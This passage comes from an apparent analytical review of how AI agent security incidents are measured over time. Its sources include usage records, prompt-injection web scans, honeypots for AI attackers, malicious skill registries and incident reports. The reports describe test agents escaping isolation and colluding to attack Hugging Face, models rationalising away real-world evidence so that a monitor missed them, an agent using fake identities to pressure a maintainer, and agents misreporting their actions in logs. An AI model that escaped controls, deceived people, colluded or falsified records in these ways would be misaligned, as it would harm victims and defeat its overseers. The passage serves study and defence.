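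The study showed analysts changing their habits over time, which the simulations couldn't. They used the Companion for almost none of the centre's tickets in the first four weeks and for 47.9% of them in the last four. Towards the end, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The rise began after the researchers had added screenshots of the evidence, which analysts could check at a glance.

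Whether such reliance makes a deployment less secure depends on how carefully people keep checking the agent's work. Banstola and colleagues think the analysts remained watchful. They point out that analysts changed verdicts they disagreed with, and that one analyst caught the Companion inventing a suspicious web address. This is reasonable evidence that the analysts did check, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so a mistake that both the Companion and the analyst made could have gone unnoticed. The figures on changed verdicts and rejected recommendations also pool the whole period, so they can't show whether analysts checked less carefully in July than in May.

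On 26 tickets, the analyst removed the Companion's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. The analysts may well have been right, since they had local knowledge. But someone reviewing only the filed reports a year later would see more certainty than the agent had expressed, and could find it harder to trace the origin of a mistake.

The Companion also changed during the study. Besides adding the screenshots, the researchers introduced a new standard prompt in July, and analysts could choose between models and write their own prompts. Of the 108 tickets, 55 ran under an analyst-written prompt. The researchers wanted the agent to change along with its users, which suits a study of work practice but makes it hard to tell which version any result applies to.

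These results don't give an incident rate, and the study wasn't designed to measure one. The Companion could only read data through a fixed set of functions, so a failed run could waste time or mislead an analyst but couldn't delete a file or send an email. Even a perfect security record would therefore have revealed little about an agent with wider powers. It would also have been limited evidence about the Companion itself. By the rule of three, no incidents in 108 independent tickets would still be consistent with a rate of almost 3% per ticket, and these tickets weren't fully independent because three people handled most of them.

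The researchers kept the kind of records that a long-term security study would need. The logs contain every message, tool call and response, along with the prompt and model versions, and the ticketing system records the analyst's final decision. Other researchers can't search those records for problems because an agreement with the centre forbids the team to share them. The team has not released the Companion's code either, because it would show attackers which threats the centre can't detect.

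## Usage records from deployed agents

The companies that supply agents hold far more data than the security centre's 108 tickets. They can follow millions of sessions in their own products over several months and see which actions a person approved. Other researchers repeatedly measure the environments agents work in by searching the web for hostile instructions, setting up decoy servers for AI attackers and checking registries of agent add-ons. These records describe real use, but the users, models and measuring tools all change during the measurement period, so a rise or fall in the numbers can have several causes.

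### Anthropic's record of Claude Code

For its February 2026 study, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from its public API, the interface that customers' own software uses. Claude labelled the activity, for example by how risky each action seemed, and the researchers saw only totals for groups of similar activity. To protect privacy, the system drops any group with too few customers, which would also hide an attack that hit only a few customers.

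Anthropic's researchers timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain the increase. Users may also have come to trust the agent with bigger jobs.

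The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the new users may have changed the mix of sessions, or that people may have returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. If new users are the reason, the longest turns could have become shorter without any existing user changing their habits. A study that ended in early January would have shown only growth in the length of these turns.

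As users gained experience, they let the agent act without manual approval more often, from about 20% of sessions when new to over 40% by 750 sessions. They also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. An interruption only shows that the user noticed something, so the records can't show how many harmful actions nobody noticed.

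The API data cover many more kinds of agent, but only as single tool calls. In a sample of 998,481 calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is probably too high, because Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement. The 0.8% still amounts to about 8,000 actions, but it is a share of actions rather than deployments. A coding agent that edits a file 500 times has 500 chances of entering the sample, compared with one for an agent that pays a single invoice. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest were tests.

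All of this evidence comes from one provider, and most of it relies on the provider's own model to interpret the data. The study shows how people supervise agents, which researchers would need to know to study security incidents, but it doesn't count those incidents.

### Learning, or who stays

Automatic approval probably rises in part because some users learn to trust their agent. The rise may also reflect who kept using the agent, since people who quit earlier are missing from the 750-session end of the curve.

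Suppose 100 people start using an agent. Twenty always let it act without approval, and eighty never do. If fifty of the cautious users quit before their 750th session, twenty trusting users and thirty cautious ones remain. The share of users who approve actions automatically has risen from 20% to 40%, even though no user has learned anything or changed their behavior.

Users at the far end of the curve are also unusually heavy users. The curve covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it 152 days later, on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. They reached that point late in the period, when the product and its models had improved. The curve could rise because users learn, because those who stay differ from those who quit, because heavy users behave differently, or because the product got better. Some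 of the rise may also come from users changing Claude Code's default setting, which requires approval for every action.

Anthropic could separate some of these explanations by plotting the behaviour of only the users who reached 750 sessions, starting from their first session. If those users also approved 40% of their early sessions automatically, the increase came from which users stayed. An office would need different precautions for each explanation. If people learn to approve automatically, staff who supervise the email agent closely in January may have stopped by June. If cautious people leave instead, the office's cautious staff may keep checking or stop using the agent.

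Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers roughly 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, but it doesn't settle this because it introduces new measures instead of extending the figures for turn length and automatic approval. It also leaves out non-interactive use, in which other software starts the agent. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity, and it is the part most like an email agent that runs whenever mail arrives.

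The follow-up does show that the mix of work changed in seven months. Sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total, while sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. If incidents happened only in sessions spent operating software, and at a constant rate within them, the overall incident rate would still have risen by half. A long study that reports one rate for all kinds of work can therefore make a change in the agents' tasks look like a change in the agents themselves.

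### OpenAI's five months of monitoring

OpenAI's record of its internal coding agents comes closer to a security study. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said in March 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest-severity alert, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

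This record has a stated time period, an approximate number of runs and a severity scale, which most published evidence on agents lacks. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, there was one moderate alert for every 20,000 runs, and fewer excluding deliberate tests. By the rule of three, the absence of top-level alerts would put their rate below about one in seven million runs. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but many probably shared a model and software. The bound also applies only to alerts, and an agent could do something serious without triggering one.

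OpenAI has some evidence on what its monitor misses. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were 30, and they were a random sample of all the bad behaviour, the monitor could be missing up to about 10% of it. With 300 reports, the limit would be about 1%. The reports are unlikely to be a random sample, however, because employees mostly report what is easy to see, and those cases are probably easier for a monitor to detect too.

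A few months later, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, according to a METR investigation summarised in Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*. The monitored agents were writing code for OpenAI's staff, while the agents in the attack were being evaluated on a different kind of task, probably with newer models. Comparing the attack with the clean record therefore doesn't show that the monitor had failed or that OpenAI's agents had become more dangerous since March.

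The contrast does show that months of good behaviour in one kind of work are weak evidence about behaviour in another. It also shows that the assumption of independence can fail badly. The 700 agents communicated with one another, so their actions were a single shared failure, which nobody could have predicted by counting separate runs.

### Hostile instructions on the web

An agent's risk also depends on what it reads. Google looked for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. It first searched for typical phrases, then used its Gemini model to separate attacks from articles about attacks, which made up most of the matches. People checked the results. Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

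This is a repeated measurement, but Google published the percentage without the counts. An increase from 25 to 33 could easily be chance, but one from 2,500 to 3,300 could not if the cases were independent. The snapshots also differ in size, so unless Google adjusted for this, part of the increase could come from scanning more pages. The archive leaves out most social media. Most of the attacks were crude, and Google saw few signs of the more advanced methods that researchers had published.

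A larger academic scan shows why the missing counts matter. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 snapshot, added results from two other search services, and confirmed about 15,400 injections. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. One template appeared on 1,463 pages belonging to only two hosts, about an eighth of the affected pages. The owner of one such site can therefore change the worldwide count sharply by adding or removing a line. Site owners had added many of the injections to keep AI systems away from their content, so these were not attacks in the usual sense.

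Khodayari and colleagues then looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages. Of the pages with an archived copy, 66% had already carried an injection twelve months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 93% three months earlier. These percentages would rise towards the present even if the total number of injections had stayed the same, because the sample included only pages that had an injection in October 2025 and left out any page whose owner had removed one before then.

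Injections appear less durable when tracked forward in time. In January 2026 the researchers revisited those embedded in the visible structure of pages and could no longer find 34% of them. By comparison, only 7% of the archived pages had lacked an injection three months before October. The two groups aren't the same, and some sites may show automated visitors a different page, so the difference can't be treated as a removal rate. To measure how long injections last, researchers would need to record new ones as they appear and track each until it disappears.

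The number of injections also does not show how many attacks succeeded. When the researchers had 13 models summarise pages containing real injections, commercial closed models followed the planted instruction in 0.6% of trials and small open models in 4.2%. The models had no tools, so a successful injection could only corrupt the summary. None of this evidence covers private email, which makes up most of what the office's agent reads.

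### Decoys for AI attackers

A honeypot is a decoy computer that defenders leave open to attack to study intruders. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) used decoy servers to look for attackers that were AI agents. They planted instructions that a language model might follow and ordinary attack software would ignore, then used reply speed to tell agents from people. Over about three months up to January 2025, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and eight possible AI agents.

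The eight counted cases may not all be AI agents. In one of the two that Reworr and Volkov describe in detail, the attacker often took more than ten seconds between commands, which suggests a person. The count may also be too low, because it excludes any AI agent that ignored the planted text. The rate of roughly one in a million attempts is now mainly of historical interest, because both models and attackers have changed a great deal since early 2025.

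Running the same decoys for years wouldn't give a reliable trend, because they detect only agents that follow planted instructions. For example, if 100 AI agents attacked in the first year and 50% followed the instructions, then 400 attacked in the second year and 5% did, the number detected would fall from 50 to 20 even though the number of attackers had quadrupled. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions. It also cites an attacking agent that recognised 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt included clues about what to look for, and 19% without those clues.

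Their alternative works without a successful injection. Before it releases the passwords the attacker wants, the decoy requires something a real service might require, such as a written record of a change. Models write these records differently, and in the researchers' tests the system picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. The writing still helped to identify the model when the researchers told agents to give a false name.

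This could make long-term tracking much better, although the new method will also become outdated. A system that compares writing with samples from 15 known models can't identify a sixteenth until someone adds it. A researcher who changes decoys should run the old and new ones side by side for a while to see how much of any jump in the count comes from the change.

### Counts of malicious add-ons

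Agents can install add-ons, often called skills, which contain written instructions and sometimes program code. ClawHub, the public registry for the OpenClaw assistant, is the best-studied source of these add-ons. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that the registry grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days between March and June 2026. But *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) covers 67,453 add-ons as of 31 May, more than Xiong and Zhang counted three weeks later. The registry may have shrunk, or the two teams may have counted different things.

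Counts of malicious add-ons vary far more. *ASTELD* (2026) traces an often-quoted series of counts from early 2026. The security company Koi Security first reported 341 malicious add-ons among 2,857. The next count was more than 824 among over 10,700, and the last was 1,184. *ASTELD* credits the second count to another company, Bitdefender, while *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a later increase in Koi's count. If the counts came from two companies using different methods, they don't show a trend. *From Instructions to Exploits* also cites a survey of two registries by the security company Snyk and reports its own count from 20 April. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) adds a very large survey from February.

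| Count | Add-ons examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Later count, Koi or Bitdefender | Over 10,700 | Over 824 | About 8% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |

The highest share is 75 times the lowest, although the two surveys appeared in the same month. Differences in which registries they covered and how they defined malicious probably explain more of the gap than time does. A few publishers also dominate the counts. One published 354 of the add-ons in the *ASTELD* series, and two accounted for 88% of those Zhao and colleagues found. An attacker who uploads hundreds of near-copies adds hundreds to the count, even though users face only one campaign.

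Survey results also depend on the scanner. Xiong and Zhang compared the three that ClawHub uses and found that they disagreed about 23,702 of 61,990 add-ons (38%). Two people then judged a sample from 276 add-ons whose exact version the researchers could match. The best scanner had flagged an estimated 61% of the add-ons that deserved a closer look, and the worst 22%. Someone who switched from the worst to the best between two surveys could find almost three times as many such add-ons in an unchanged registry.

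Even a perfect scanner would miss add-ons that appeared and disappeared between scans. On 15 July, less than three months after their first count, Zhao and colleagues could identify only 23 of their 627 malicious add-ons in the registry. By comparison, 97.5% of all the add-ons that Xiong and Zhang saw in June were still there in July, though over a shorter interval. Malicious add-ons evidently disappear from the registry much faster than ordinary ones, which is good for new users but doesn't help an office that installed one in April and still has it.

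An add-on can also stay in the registry and change, as in a rug pull. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly treated add-ons as fixed objects, and uses public GitHub edit histories to reconstruct how they developed. Such histories make long-term research much easier, as long as they remain public. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public archive of ClawHub's files became inaccessible and the registry stopped providing the text of users' comments. They could continue only because they had saved their own copies.

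### Agents that nobody uses

Arrakis Security, a vendor, examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over twelve weeks. Help Net Security reports that 76% of the agents that were switched on had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days. The vendor's chief executive says most companies have nobody who owns such an agent and would remove it.

These numbers are an indication at best. Arrakis's customers may differ from other companies, and a security vendor has a commercial interest in finding forgotten agents. Some of the agents also run only monthly or quarterly. A quarterly agent will look abandoned after 60 days even if it works as planned, so the 180-day figure is the better guide.

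If the true share of idle agents is anywhere near this high, it affects every incident rate calculated per agent. If idle agents made up 76% of a company's 30,000 incident-free agent-months, only 7,200 active agent-months would remain, and the company could claim only fewer than one incident per 2,400 agent-months instead of fewer than one per 10,000. Idle agents still need to be counted because they keep their passwords and connections, and Arrakis found that about a quarter of them could still be started from outside the organisation. A company that publishes an incident rate should therefore report both how many agents it has switched on and how many actually ran.

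## Incident reports, registries and surveys

Incident reports trace a known harm back to its causes, so they often explain one failure well but don't show how much other activity went smoothly. Usage records cover a large amount of activity, which researchers then search for harm. In the summer of 2026, two AI developers and a government institute published incident reports detailed enough to show when an incident happened, when somebody noticed it and when the public heard about it. Registries collect reports like these, and researchers use surveys to ask organisations about incidents that may never have become public.

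### How long incidents stayed hidden

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of versions of its models that lacked the safeguards customers' versions have. Its agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (The Record) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

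The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 test runs, starting on 23 July. By the next day, staff had found three incidents in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems during a hacking exercise that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes all three, the earliest of which dated from April. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in a later assessment.

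The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in the same week. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that acted against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent created fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* dates the public disclosure to 4 August.

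| Incident | Happened | Discovered | Made public | Time to discovery | Discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | September | 6–8 months | Under 2 months |
| Earliest of Anthropic's other three | April | 24 July | 30 July | 85–114 days | 6 days |
| Hugging Face attack, noticed by the victim | 11–13 July | 11–13 July | 16 July | 0–2 days | 3–5 days |
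| Hugging Face attack, traced by OpenAI | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 7–9 days | 1 day |
| AISI's test runs | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | 0–3 days | 7 days |

The delays probably differ so much because the level of monitoring varied. Hugging Face was watching its live systems and AISI had general monitoring of its network, but nobody had searched Anthropic's transcripts for this kind of problem before 23 July. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the break-in. The runs were short by comparison, with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

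These delays don't fit the exponential pattern assumed in the earlier detection-lag formula, in which every hidden incident has the same chance of being discovered each week. Three of Anthropic's incidents came to light within two days because another company's announcement prompted a search. The table can't give an average delay either, because it contains only incidents already found. If an incident from July 2026 stays hidden as long as the January one did, nobody will know about it before the end of the year.

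Even the date an incident began can be hard to determine. OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service on 12 May, and by 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet without permission. An internal team saw some of this around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders linked it to a hacking evaluation but advised that the run didn't need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

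OpenAI therefore took about nine days to connect its agents to the attack, counting from 11 July, or 55 days, counting from the unauthorised access on 26 May. The second count is debatable, because the activity in May came from other training runs. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Staff had seen warning signs several times, but the managers responsible for incident response hadn't grasped what they meant. A study that records only when an alert went off would miss this delay. For example, an office might get an alert in March that its email agent has contacted an unfamiliar address, and realise only in June that the agent was sending out contracts.

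### First accounts that later changed

Anthropic found its fourth incident because it was assembling transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate. The July search, which relied on AI agents to find the relevant runs, had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case of similar or worse severity. This result makes another large omission less likely, though Claude did much of the checking.

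Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, because Claude had been told it had no internet access and seemed to believe that everything it attacked was part of the exercise. In the later assessment, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. It had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

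The later analysis gives people a reason to worry about the same models in other settings, although Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Someone who read only the July report might conclude that fixing the network connection was enough.

The assessment also shows how a monitor can bias a count of incidents. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have caught the three incidents from the July report. They caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic considers that case the most worrying. A company that counted incidents with this monitor alone could record the fewest for the models that are best at explaining away their own behaviour. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, caught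 these behaviours reliably, but Anthropic tested them on incidents it already knew about.

Hugging Face revised its account too. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, later corrected the stated length of the attack and its description of the datasets, and on 30 July corrected what it had said about third parties. Anyone who compiles incidents from first reports should record which version they used and check each case again after a few months.

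METR has proposed independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. The accounts of these four incidents may therefore change again.

### Seven hundred agents, one failure

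Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the most detailed outside account of the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them are METR staff members, and the other is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was accelerating, over 90% quickly took part.

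This is strong evidence that agents' failures can be correlated. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents and each had independently had a 2.3% chance of joining, about 700 would be expected to join, and repeating the test would usually produce between 650 and 750. But these agents recruited one another through a board that a single agent had set up. If no agent had set one up, the number might have been close to zero. A report of "700 incidents in 30,000 runs" would therefore look much more precise than it was.

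The investigation has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact non-public information, though they say the text marks any important redactions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July. OpenAI's own investigation process was outside their remit, so they didn't check when the company had noticed what, and OpenAI is the only source for the dates of its early alerts.

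The agents also interfered with some of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated misreported the agent's actions in places. The changes were small, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, not human investigators. But long-term studies depend heavily on logs, and an agent that can alter its own log can cause later studies to undercount incidents.

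Anthropic's incidents were correlated because all four happened in exercises built by the same outside company, Irregular, and four of the seven runs in those incidents attacked the same target. OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, said on 4 August that its models had also reached the public internet while Irregular was testing them, again because of a configuration mistake.

### Incidents with a known number of runs

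AISI's report is unusual in giving the number of evaluation runs. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs (8%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions but says they weren't separate incidents, since most came from one sustained effort by one agent.

The overall rate hides large differences between models. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in a single run. The counts by model are therefore:

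| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 would be about 11% to 35%. The true uncertainty is greater because one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts and later agents followed them.

These rates come from a demanding test. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and had the developers' hacking safeguards switched off. Mistakes in some prompts also led agents to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its limits, though agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. An office can't use the 21% to estimate how often an email agent built on Mythos 5 would deceive someone.

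The incident rate in Anthropic's figures depends heavily on which runs are counted. Its July report found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. After the wider search, it knew of four incidents among 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500, even though the number of known incidents rose, because the second count included huge numbers of records from other kinds of work. The first covered hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. Both rates are valid, but the first is closer to the risk of running such a test.

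Outside researchers disagree about what these cases show. In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell stresses that people had told the agents to hack and given them the means to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, thinks that similar behaviour in several developers' models suggests a problem that is hard to train away. Mitchell's point is a good reason not to apply the rates to ordinary office work. Hobbhahn's argument doesn't depend on a rate, but it would be stronger if the cases were more varied. All of them involved agents doing hacking exercises, several of which were built by the same company.

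All the incidents in the first table arose in testing, not in customers' use of a product. Part of the reason may be that such incidents are rarer in customers' use, since the tests left out safeguards that customers have. Anthropic found that the hacking filters in one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents in its July report. But developers also keep complete transcripts of their tests and can search millions of them in a few weeks. Few customers have anything similar, so a comparable failure in an office would be much more likely to go unnoticed.

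### Fifteen clean releases

Attackers can also wait before making a tool malicious. One example is postmark-mcp, an add-on that connects agents to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) reports that postmark-mcp went through 15 clean releases before a later one added code that stole emails, a tactic known as a rug pull. The count of 15 is second-hand, because Kodathala takes the case from the company Beam AI.

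An office that had inspected all of the first 15 releases would have found nothing wrong. If those releases were 15 independent trials, the rule of three would still allow up to about a 20% chance that the next one is malicious. Even that limit isn't justified, because an attacker decides when to strike and may wait until enough people trust the tool. More clean releases could make an attack more profitable, and so more likely.

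Fifteen releases might take a year or a few weeks, so the number doesn't show how long a study needed to run. A study would have caught the change only if it was still running when the next release came out. Short checks on every update would work better here than one long inspection of the first version.

Other supply-chain attacks end within hours. Kodathala also cites compromised versions of LiteLLM, a software package for working with language models, that people downloaded about 47,000 times in the three hours they were available. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A monthly registry scan would probably miss both attacks, and postmark-mcp would have passed a single inspection in its first weeks.

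### What a registry can count

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures and court records, and found 602 candidates, then merged 115 duplicates. Each record must link to a source and include a supporting quotation. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the team doesn't report how often two people would independently agree.

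The registry distinguishes between harm that someone suffered and harm that a researcher showed to be possible. Kumar and colleagues classify EchoLeak, the 2025 weakness in Microsoft's Copilot, as a demonstration because they found no documented harm to a customer. The Replit agent's deletion of a live database counts as real harm. Of 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm.

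It would be easy to read this as a 24% chance that an agent will cause harm. Kumar and colleagues reject that reading because the 336 are published events, not a sample of agents in use. An agent that spends a year sorting mail without trouble never enters the registry. The share mostly depends on how events become public, as the figures for all 487 records show:

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
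|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness reported through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If researchers published more demonstrations, the share of records involving real harm would fall, even if agents became no safer. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm. Excluding that site raises the share from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

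The share of records with real harm can even move in the opposite direction from the risk. Suppose the number of harmful events doubles from 81 to 162 over some period, the number of other records stays at 255, and people use agents ten times as much. The share with real harm would rise from 24% to 39%, but the number of harmful events per use would fall by 80%.

A comparison by autonomy has the same problem. Harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents, but this gap isn't good evidence for keeping people in control, because the two groups have different mixes of sources. Of the 59 records about fully autonomous agents, 33 came from attacks in actual use or failures without an attacker, where harm is almost always present, compared with only 7 of the 83 records about assistants. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full registry so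 that each level of autonomy had the same mix of sources, the share of records with harm ranged only from 34% to 45%. Autonomy may still increase risk, but this registry can't show that it does.

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. InjecAgent, a prompt injection benchmark, covers only three of the registry's twelve types of system. All 1,054 of its cases involve an attacker, so they can't show whether an agent would delete a database on its own. The collection of incidents behind ROGUE-AI pointed to the same gap.

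The share of failures without an attacker differs between the two collections, though. Of the 81 harmful events that Kumar and colleagues attribute to generative agents, 34 (42%) had no attacker and 44 were attacks in actual use. In the ROGUE-AI collection, 86% had no attacker. The two teams searched different sources and defined their categories differently, so neither percentage is a safe guide to how an office should divide its security budget.

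Registries also give very different events equal weight. An attack campaign gets one record however many victims it has, so an attack by 700 agents would count the same as one deleted mailbox. This avoids counting one shared failure 700 times, but it hides the difference in damage. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't indicate whether a security control worked. The registry therefore offers little help to an office that wants to know which controls prevent incidents, and controls that work seldom make the news. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. The employer therefore has an interest in which events the registry includes and how it labels them.

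### A proposal for better reports

Many of these gaps come from the original reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to propose what an organisation should record when someone compromises an agent. A report on an ordinary AI system might need only one input and its output, but an agent can go wrong over many steps, so the paper recommends recording the whole sequence.

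For the office's email agent, this would include the messages it read, the reasoning it produced, every change to its memory, every tool it used, whose identity it was using and who had given it the task. Pustozerova and colleagues want organisations to record how much freedom the agent was supposed to have and how much it had in practice. An office's rules may require staff to approve every reply, for example, while the staff approve everything without looking.

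They warn that a legal minimum of six months for keeping logs may be too short for a compromise that develops slowly. Anthropic's January incident suggests that this concern is realistic, although the incident was a short run that nobody had checked rather than a slow compromise. Anthropic found it in August, when any log kept for exactly six months would already have been deleted.

More detailed records could reveal trade secrets or private correspondence, and an attacker might cause an incident just to get confidential information into the report. A compromised agent might also alter the log, as some of OpenAI's agents did. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest keeping records in a form that reveals tampering, and separating the evidence an organisation stores from the part it discloses. They leave open which items should be mandatory and how to store so much material efficiently. Their scheme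 is preliminary, and they present no trial showing that organisations could complete the reports or that the reports would help investigators.

The proposal would help researchers learn more about individual incidents than about how often they happen. The items it lists describe the agent that failed, not the agents that worked normally over the same period. Even if every office reported every compromise perfectly, researchers would still need to know how many agents those offices had been running. The proposal also focuses on agents that someone has attacked, though it mentions that parts of the scheme might help with the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, in which the agents did the attacking.

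### What "88% of organisations" means

Surveys can reach organisations that never publish an incident. Kodathala cites a 2026 survey in which 88% of organisations had a "confirmed or suspected AI agent security incident" in the previous year. Kodathala's source is a news article, not the survey itself, and the sentence with the figure omits who paid for the survey, how many people answered and the exact question. Without these details, the 88% is weak evidence of how often agents cause harm.

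The 88% figure combines confirmed and suspected incidents. It would be the same whether 10 of every 100 organisations had confirmed an incident and another 78 had suspected one, or all 88 had confirmed one. Some respondents may count a blocked attack or a strange reply from a chatbot, while others may count only stolen data. Surveys also miss incidents that nobody has noticed, like those at the two organisations that learned of their break-ins from Anthropic. The figure could therefore be too high or too low.

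Even a perfectly worded question would measure the share of organisations with at least one incident, which isn't an incident rate. Suppose every organisation runs m agents, and each agent independently has a probability p of an incident during the year. The share of organisations with at least one incident is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

Setting this to 0.88 gives p = 88% if each organisation has one agent, about 2.1% if it has 100, and about 0.2% if it has 1,000. The survey result is therefore compatible with both agents that nearly always cause trouble and agents that rarely do.

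The formula also shows why two surveys can give different figures when the agents are equally secure. If one survey gave 65% and another 88%, both with 100 agents per organisation, the rates per agent would be about 1.0% and 2.1%. But if the organisations in the second survey had twice as many agents, the rates would be about the same. The second survey's higher figure could also come from a broader definition of an incident, or from a sample with more security staff, who would know about more incidents.

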